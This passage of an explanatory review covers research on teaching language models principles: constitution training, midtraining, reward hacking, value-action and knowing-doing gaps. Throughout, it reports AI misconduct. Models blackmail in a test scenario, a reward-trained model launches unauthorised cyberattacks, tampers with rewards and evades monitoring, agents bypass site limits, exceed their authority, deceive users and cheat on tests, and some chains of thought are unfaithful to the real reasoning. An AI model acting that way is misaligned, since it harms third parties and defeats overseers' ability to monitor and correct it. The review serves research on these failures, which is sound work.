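Another drawback of training on temptations like those in the test is that the developer can no longer learn much from the score, as with the revisions to *Missing*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

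Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models that knew the constitution best also tended to commit less blackmail, which is some evidence that they hadn't just learned to recite it. But models, including Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as if some of them had learned the constitution as facts about somebody else.

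*MoralReason* (2025) describes training on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, with rewards both for the decision and for reasoning in the style of a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism. The training carried over to new scenarios. Because the rewards covered both, the result can't show whether rewarding the decision alone would have worked as well.

### Better reasons or more rules?

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explanation can change what a model learns from the same examples. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the taste to a preference for affordable things, and the other's to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.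 Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

The same method worked on scenarios like the one with Kyle. Li and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, on documents about a set of principles and then on conversations that followed them. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with a chain of thought, as in deliberative alignment, left misconduct at 48% and 14%, respectively. The comparison is a little unfair to deliberative alignment because the researchers left out that method's final round of reinforcement learning. When they used far more conversations, up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with either kind of training.

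The paper's most useful experiment compared adding reasons with adding more rules. It used three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with an explanation of each, and a version as long as the second that divided each rule into many subrules. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone, so the experiment doesn't support a simple preference for reasons over rules.

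Models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act, and explanations had a clearer advantage against this fault.

| Version of the rules | Qwen2.5-32B: rules misused | Qwen3-32B: rules misused |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Added subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Added explanations | 2% | 0% |

A model that has learned a rule's purpose is apparently less able to twist the rule's wording. However, this study and *Teaching Claude Why* both came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic had already committed to explaining its rules.

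### When 2% of the examples disagree

An outside team, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, models can't have learned its rules from ordinary text.

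The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the Charter also had the lowest price. When the Charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment, in which training on documents settled a question that the examples had left open.

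The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the clerk chose the cheaper crew in violation of the Charter. After this change, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, even though the documents contained over 2,000 times as much text as the changed examples.

The reversal is less irrational than it looks, because the examples were much better evidence of what this clerk does than any number of documents about what clerks should do. A clerk who always seeks the lowest price would have made all 8,192 choices, while a clerk who follows the Charter would have made only 8,028 of them. If the other 164 are independent, and each is only twice as likely to come from the price-seeking clerk, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds in favor of that clerk by 2^164, or about 10^49.

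In conversation, the model still recited the Charter and claimed to put rules before profit about as often as the model that followed them. This should worry developers, because no one could have told from interviewing the two models about their principles which one would keep to them.

Principles that the examples didn't cover had a modest effect. The Charter has seven clauses, and in another experiment the researchers demonstrated five in the examples and covered the other two only in the documents. Use of those two clauses was 53% in one model and 37% in another, compared with 19% and 26% respectively in models that had never seen the Charter. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing any clerk applying them. Lehman and colleagues similarly suspected that graduate students needed practice in applying statistical rules as well as lessons in them.

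Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in one simple setting, and developers may have better methods than the published ones. But Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues. In that study, the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the model was later trained to reason, and there was no clear improvement on realistic tasks.

### Does behaviour follow the reward?

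These results fit the view that a model's behaviour follows whatever its training rewarded, and that principles affect it only where the rewards don't. The main worry is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests its program must pass. If training rewards cheating, a model may learn to cheat regardless of its constitution.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a large scale. Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's real training environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, this model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid monitoring. It did what would raise its score, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Baines and colleagues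 note that it looked just like an ordinary model in conversation.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a model in an earlier Anthropic study that had learned to cheat sabotaged code for the study itself. Further training on human preferences led to the same split between talk and work: the model behaved well in conversation but not in programming.

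That article's headline suggests a complication for the reward theory. If strict instructions against cheating make a model more likely to sabotage and lie later, the reward alone can't determine what the model learns, because the same cheating has different effects under different instructions. Perhaps a model rewarded for cheating learns only to cheat, unless the cheating breaks a rule, in which case it learns to disregard rules.

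By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived reinforcement learning and even grew. But they chose training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the rewards agreed with the principles. Baines and colleagues used rewards that were equally consistent with following the Charter and choosing the lowest price. Without a chain of thought, the model then usually chose the cheapest crew, and the Charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 when the same model learned from examples. Choosing the lowest price may be an easier rule to learn than following the Charter.

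The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it, and they want developers to find ways to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. Li's experiments and the 90% result show that principles can guide a model when its examples leave the choice open. Nothing so far shows that principles can still guide a model when rewards consistently favour something else, so faulty rewards are a more urgent problem than the wording of a constitution.

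### Stated values and chosen actions

Developers often ask a model about its values. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, checked whether a model's answers predict the actions it chooses. They tested models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings, each pairing a country with a topic, such as work in India. Each model rated its agreement with a value in a setting, and separately chose between two written actions, one of which expressed the value.

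The answers conflicted in 14 to 19% of cases, depending on the model. For work in India, for instance, one model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team and enforce its own deadlines.

The study's main measure makes the gap look much bigger. GPT-3.5-turbo gets an "alignment rate" of only 0.18, although its two answers matched 81% of the time. The measure is an F1 score that ignores cases in which the model both agreed with a value and chose the action expressing it, and those were most of the cases. But a high match rate isn't strong evidence of consistency, because many answers would match by chance. If a model agreed 75% of the time in both tasks and its answers were unrelated, they would still match in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

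Some of the mismatches aren't really inconsistencies. One model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting, but chose to criticise members of its group when it disagreed with them rather than give them "unwavering support". Many loyal people would do the same. The models also chose between two sentences instead of acting, so the study compares two kinds of statement, and its evidence reaches level 2 at best.

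In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons 13 models gave for their choices in six moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models that scored the responses placed 86% of them in the top two stages, compared with about 20% of adults' reasoning. The stage of the reasons mostly matched the stage of the choices, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered typical of a lower stage.

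That last finding depends on assigning a stage to a choice. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, because two people can both steal the drug, one out of respect for life and the other out of fear of what the family will say. The stronger result is that the reasoning varied little. The models used the same elevated style for a broken promise as for a lifeboat dilemma, which suggests that they had learned how moral reasoning sounds but doesn't show that they had learned nothing else.

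### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Jonathan Haidt suspects that people reach a conclusion first and find the reasons afterwards, and the same doubt applies to models. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that process, so they look for signs of a mismatch. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research and describes one approach, which is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or rephrase it. If researchers put an error in a crucial step and the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

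Another approach is to ask a model a question and its reverse. It might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the arguments must have settled at least one answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such failures using ordinary questions without misleading hints. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* adds that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that even reasoning that appears faithful can omit a key factor, which makes the model hard to monitor.

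Besides reasoning unfaithfully, a model can state the right principle and then openly act against it, which is closer to the knowing-doing gap in people. Before its extra training, a model in the scenario with Kyle wrote that using his affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then argued that its goal was too important to give up. Some of the clerks in Baines and colleagues' experiment quoted the Charter word for word in their chains of thought, used it to narrow down the crews, and chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had forgotten part of the Charter or were ignoring it.

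A monitor that reads the chain of thought might catch the second kind of failure, since the conflict is written there. Unfaithful reasoning is harder to catch because it may look sound.

### Conduct outside alignment tests

The scenarios with Kyle are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from real work. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the original scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as if writing science fiction. A model could also recognise a scenario like this as a test and behave better than usual. Records of what models do in other settings avoid part of this problem.

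Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misconduct on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

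These acts are much less dramatic than blackmail, and probably harder to prevent by teaching ethics. Most people can see that blackmail is wrong without reading a constitution. But shortening a link to fetch a page may look merely resourceful to an agent that doesn't recognise that somebody set the limit on purpose. As with sunk costs and sample sizes, the difficulty is noticing that a familiar principle applies.

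A more serious case tests whether a model acts wrongly only because it thinks nothing is real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had acted wrongly during exercises where they were told to carry out cyberattacks. The researchers edited one transcript to make the situation look more real and less like a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still attacked. Anthropic points out that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for an attack. However, the company has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably learned the reasons for its rules as well as the rules themselves.

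Other developers' models misbehave too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent's steps could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. NIST, the US standards agency, has found agents cheating on tests of ability by looking up information they were supposed to do without. In newer simulations, Anthropic has observed agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

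These reports describe real conduct, some of it unrelated to any alignment test, so they reach level 3 as descriptions. They don't show what effect the training had, because they list incidents without counting the tasks that went well. No one has published a comparison of the same model at work with and without training on reasons.

A developer could make that comparison by randomly assigning internal tasks to two versions of a model. If misconduct occurred in one task in 10,000 and the training halved that rate, each version would need about 470,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large AI companies could collect that many, but they would also need a reliable way to spot misconduct in the logs, and reading the models' own explanations would not be enough.

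## Language models taught rules of probability and choice

The rules of probability give an exact answer, at least in a simple task, so researchers can score every choice a model makes. That is harder with a principle like transparency, because people can disagree about what it requires in a particular case. To teach a model a rule of probability, developers can instruct it to follow the rule, train it on examples of choices that follow the rule, or reward good results and leave the method open. Researchers have tried all three, with very different results.

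### Learning a traveller's tastes

Bayesian updating means applying Bayes's rule each time new evidence arrives, so that the conclusion from one piece of evidence is the starting point for the next. Suppose a travel agent thinks a new customer is equally likely to care most about price or about speed. Customers who care about price are three times as likely as the others to choose a cheap flight with two stops. The customer chooses such a flight twice:

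After the first choice: 1:1 × 3 = 3:1, a 75% chance that the customer cares most about price

After the second choice: 3:1 × 3 = 9:1, a 90% chance

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on this kind of problem. Over five rounds with the same simulated customer, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each of the 624 possible customers has different tastes in these features.

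The researchers also wrote a program that reasons ideally. It starts by treating all 624 customers as equally likely, rules out those who would not have made the observed choices, and recommends the flight that best suits the average of the rest. After five rounds, it finds the customer's favourite in a new set of three flights 81% of the time. It sometimes misses because five choices usually leave several possible customers. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 37% after both one round and five, when guessing would give 33%. People who played the assistant reached 47%.

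The researchers then trained copies of Gemma on 6,240 sample conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the customer's true favourite. In the other, it made the ideal program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Neither set explained Bayes's rule. The table shows how often each copy found the favourite after five rounds.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal program's guesses | Benchmark |
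|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (ideal program) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (ideal program) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (model trained on shopping) |

The copies had trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping count as transfer to new problems (level 2). The hotel task closely resembled the flight task, but the shopping task used descriptions of real products, such as shirts and beds, and the customers' possible wishes were too varied for anyone to write an ideal program. Two other small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, showed the same pattern on all three tasks.

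### Why wrong guesses taught more than right answers

The ideal program sometimes guesses wrong, yet models trained on its guesses do better than models trained on the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues suspect that copying educated guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain. A more basic problem is that the model can't always reason its way to the correct answer, because nothing in the conversation could reveal the customer's favourite before the customer has chosen anything. The ideal program's guess always follows from the evidence so far, so the model can learn the method behind it.

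The test exaggerates how much this training matters for real customers. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption fails in the test because the simulated customers are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. When 500 people took the customer's role, the untrained models did well from the start, though they didn't improve as they saw more choices. Copies trained on the ideal program's guesses still beat those trained on correct answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. Arkes warned that people's shortcuts can look like biases in an experiment but may work well outside it, and the same applies to these models.

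The trained copies also did better with real people than the ideal program did. People's choices didn't always match the tastes they had stated, and the program was ideal only if customers never made mistakes, because a single careless choice could make it rule out their true tastes.

A model might imitate Bayesian choices without estimating a customer's tastes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates inside Qiu's trained copies of Gemma. They fitted simple formulas, called probes, that read the estimates from the model's internal activity. They then overwrote part of that activity with a pattern typical of customers with different tastes. A model that uses its estimate should change its recommendation whenever the new tastes call for a different flight, and otherwise keep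 it the same. The copy trained on the ideal program's guesses scored 77% on this test, while the copy trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

The researchers also fed each copy's internal estimates into the ideal program's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal program only from 84% to 86% in the copy trained on guesses, but from 69% to 78% in the copy trained on correct answers, so the latter held information about the customer that it wasn't using. Researchers can measure this knowing-doing gap without relying on what the model writes about itself. However, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flights, so it is unclear whether the same internal estimates explain the transfer to shopping.

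### Stating a customer's tastes and acting on them

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the ideal program's best estimate of the customer's tastes. It learned this well enough that picking the best flight based on its stated estimates would have been right 79% of the time. But the model's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both tasks raised this to 78%, so teaching the model to state the right estimates was a poor substitute for also showing it the choices that follow from them.

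Conversely, training can improve a model's recommendations without improving its stated estimates. After training on the ideal program's guesses, Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, up from 37%. But flights worked out from its stated estimates about the customer were right only 36% of the time, about the same as before. Testing only those estimates would have suggested that the training had failed.

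### Telling a model to use Bayes's rule

Instructions require far fewer resources than training, but they hardly improved Gemma's flight choices. Gemma scored 39% when Qiu and colleagues told it to think step by step. It scored 38% even when they put the ideal program's estimate of the customer's tastes into the prompt, so that Gemma only had to pick a matching flight.

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested instructions on a larger scale. One of the researchers, Mellers, helped run the forecasting tournament described earlier, and some of the prompts resemble its training course. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions about events in December of that year, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy. Each model answered with a plain prompt and with 37 variations, some of which asked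 it to start from a base rate, imagine that its forecast had failed, or reason in a Bayesian way.

Most prompt variations made little difference, but the Bayesian one made forecasts worse. It raised the Brier score by 0.03, on a version of the scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged about 0.216, so the increase removed most of their advantage over that baseline. The Bayesian prompt also made forecasts more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, up from 13. That can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt to think step by step moved forecasts to an average of 17 points from 50% without making them less accurate. The models may have made up precise likelihoods and then based their forecasts on them. A second experiment, which included two early reasoning models, gives this idea some support. The only prompt that clearly did harm there asked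 for odds, then for new odds under several conditions, and then for a final answer.

The most promising instruction was to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It improved scores by 0.014, or about 6%, which is in the range of the human course's yearly gains. The improvement wasn't significant in the main analysis, even after correcting only once for the number of prompts (p = 0.13). The published table seems to apply that correction twice, which makes the result look weaker than it is. The benefit was significant in a simpler analysis, so asking for a base rate may help a little, as it seemed to help people.

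These models are now old, and current models may respond differently to the same prompts. Professional forecasters led the best bots by about 20 points in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, and by much less in its spring 2026 tournament.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A developer can also skip the rules and reward a model for being right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 forecasting questions that other models had written from news articles. A later question, which models wrote by the same method, asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. For each question, the model gave a short answer, such as a name, and a probability q that the answer was right. The researchers scored it with a version of the Brier score in which higher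 is better:

right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

Like the ordinary Brier score, this rule rewards honest probabilities. But when it was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown". The rule therefore gave the model little incentive to look for good guesses on hard questions.

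Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's accuracy but made its probabilities so unreliable that it would have scored better by stating 0% every time. The best reward added the reward for correct answers to the one for accurate probabilities. The average reward for the 10% guess then rises to 0.11, and the model still gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence, because the bonus for a right answer doesn't depend on q. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

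The researchers tested the final model, OpenForecaster, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. Both its accuracy and its probabilities had improved, and it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. Its longer-term forecasts also contradicted each other less, improving by 44% on a measure of how much a gambler could gain by betting on the contradictions. The training didn't teach it that probabilities must be coherent, so rewarding results can bring a model closer to a norm it wasn't taught.

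The forecasts are level 1 evidence, since the model practised forecasting. But its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which covers obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which cover academic subjects. This is level 2 evidence, and weather forecasters, for example, fail to make this kind of transfer. But the training may only have lowered the model's confidence, as a calibration course did with the Canadian intelligence analysts. If the original model was overconfident on all three tests, that alone would have improved its calibration on each of them. Testing OpenForecaster on questions where the original model was underconfident would show whether the training did more than lower its confidence.

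### Working out the best button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model must decide how much to experiment. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of buttons. Each button's reward varies by chance, and some buttons give more on average than others. If the model always presses the button that has given the best rewards so far, it may never find a better one.

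A standard solution, called the upper confidence bound, gives each button a bonus for being unfamiliar and picks the highest total. In one common version, a button's value is

value = average payment so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) ÷ presses of this button)

Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has given an average reward of 0.5 over 16 presses and the blue button 0.3 over 4. Adding each button's bonus gives red a value of 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11 and blue a value of 0.3 + 1.22 = 1.52, so the next press should be blue. The bonus for an untried button is infinite, so the method starts by trying every button once.

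The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the best button correctly in 87% of its reasoning texts. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The paper's chart may show these actions as shares of all presses rather than of those that followed correct reasoning, but even then the model followed its correct calculation only about a quarter of the time.

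Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward two smaller versions of Gemma for what they earned, and both earned more after training. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them before training, and this rose by 12 percentage points afterward. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons increased exploration much further. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning did barely better than one without this training that wrote its reasoning out.

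The paper reports that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap in the largest model and tested the training on the smaller two. *PaperGuide* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training for reading research papers. When the model had identified the best of three buttons, it pressed that button 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% afterwards. The improvement is small, given that random pressing would hit the identified button a third of the time, and even after training the model identified the best button in fewer than one in five cases.

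Training on examples worked better than training with rewards. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model on records of the standard method at work, it did about as well as the method itself, whether or not the records included any reasoning. They also found a remedy that, like a default in a pension plan, changes the situation instead of the reasoner. With no further training, the largest version of Gemma does almost as well as the standard method if it has to try every button once before it starts choosing.

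### Newer models

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, looked for a similar gap in 18 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1. Most were fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning. The researchers paused simulated tasks, such as finding objects in a house or applying an airline's rules, almost 20,000 times. At each pause, they asked a system what to do next and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

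GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 88% of cases. It chose wrongly in about 10% of cases when it had answered every factual question correctly, and in 30% when it had missed one. Errors made with all the facts right were 85% of the total, but that share doesn't by itself show a large gap between knowing and doing, because the model nearly always got the facts right. The facts also didn't always determine the best action, so some of these errors may have come from missing knowledge that the questions didn't cover.

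The gap is clearer when the facts determine the right choice. Li, Krishnan and Padman built such cases and found models that answered every factual question correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but did 20 to 45 percentage points worse when they had to do both at once. Similarly, when a written policy changed, systems read the new rule correctly but acted on it in only 22 to 72% of cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a starker failure, in which a model moving around a grid correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and chose that direction anyway. The paper gives only three such examples, too few to show how often this happens.

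One remedy is to have ordinary software take the last step. When Li, Krishnan and Padman used a short program to turn the models' own factual answers into an action, 96 to 100% of the actions were correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends having a separate program run any algorithm that a model writes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami took much the same approach when they used a computer to correct intelligence analysts' probabilities.

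Software can take over only if someone can specify which facts matter and what follows from them. People can specify these for buttons and airline rules, but Qiu and colleagues could not do so even for online shopping. In the simulated house, giving one of the fast models more facts raised its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, while telling it what to aim for next raised it by 16 points.
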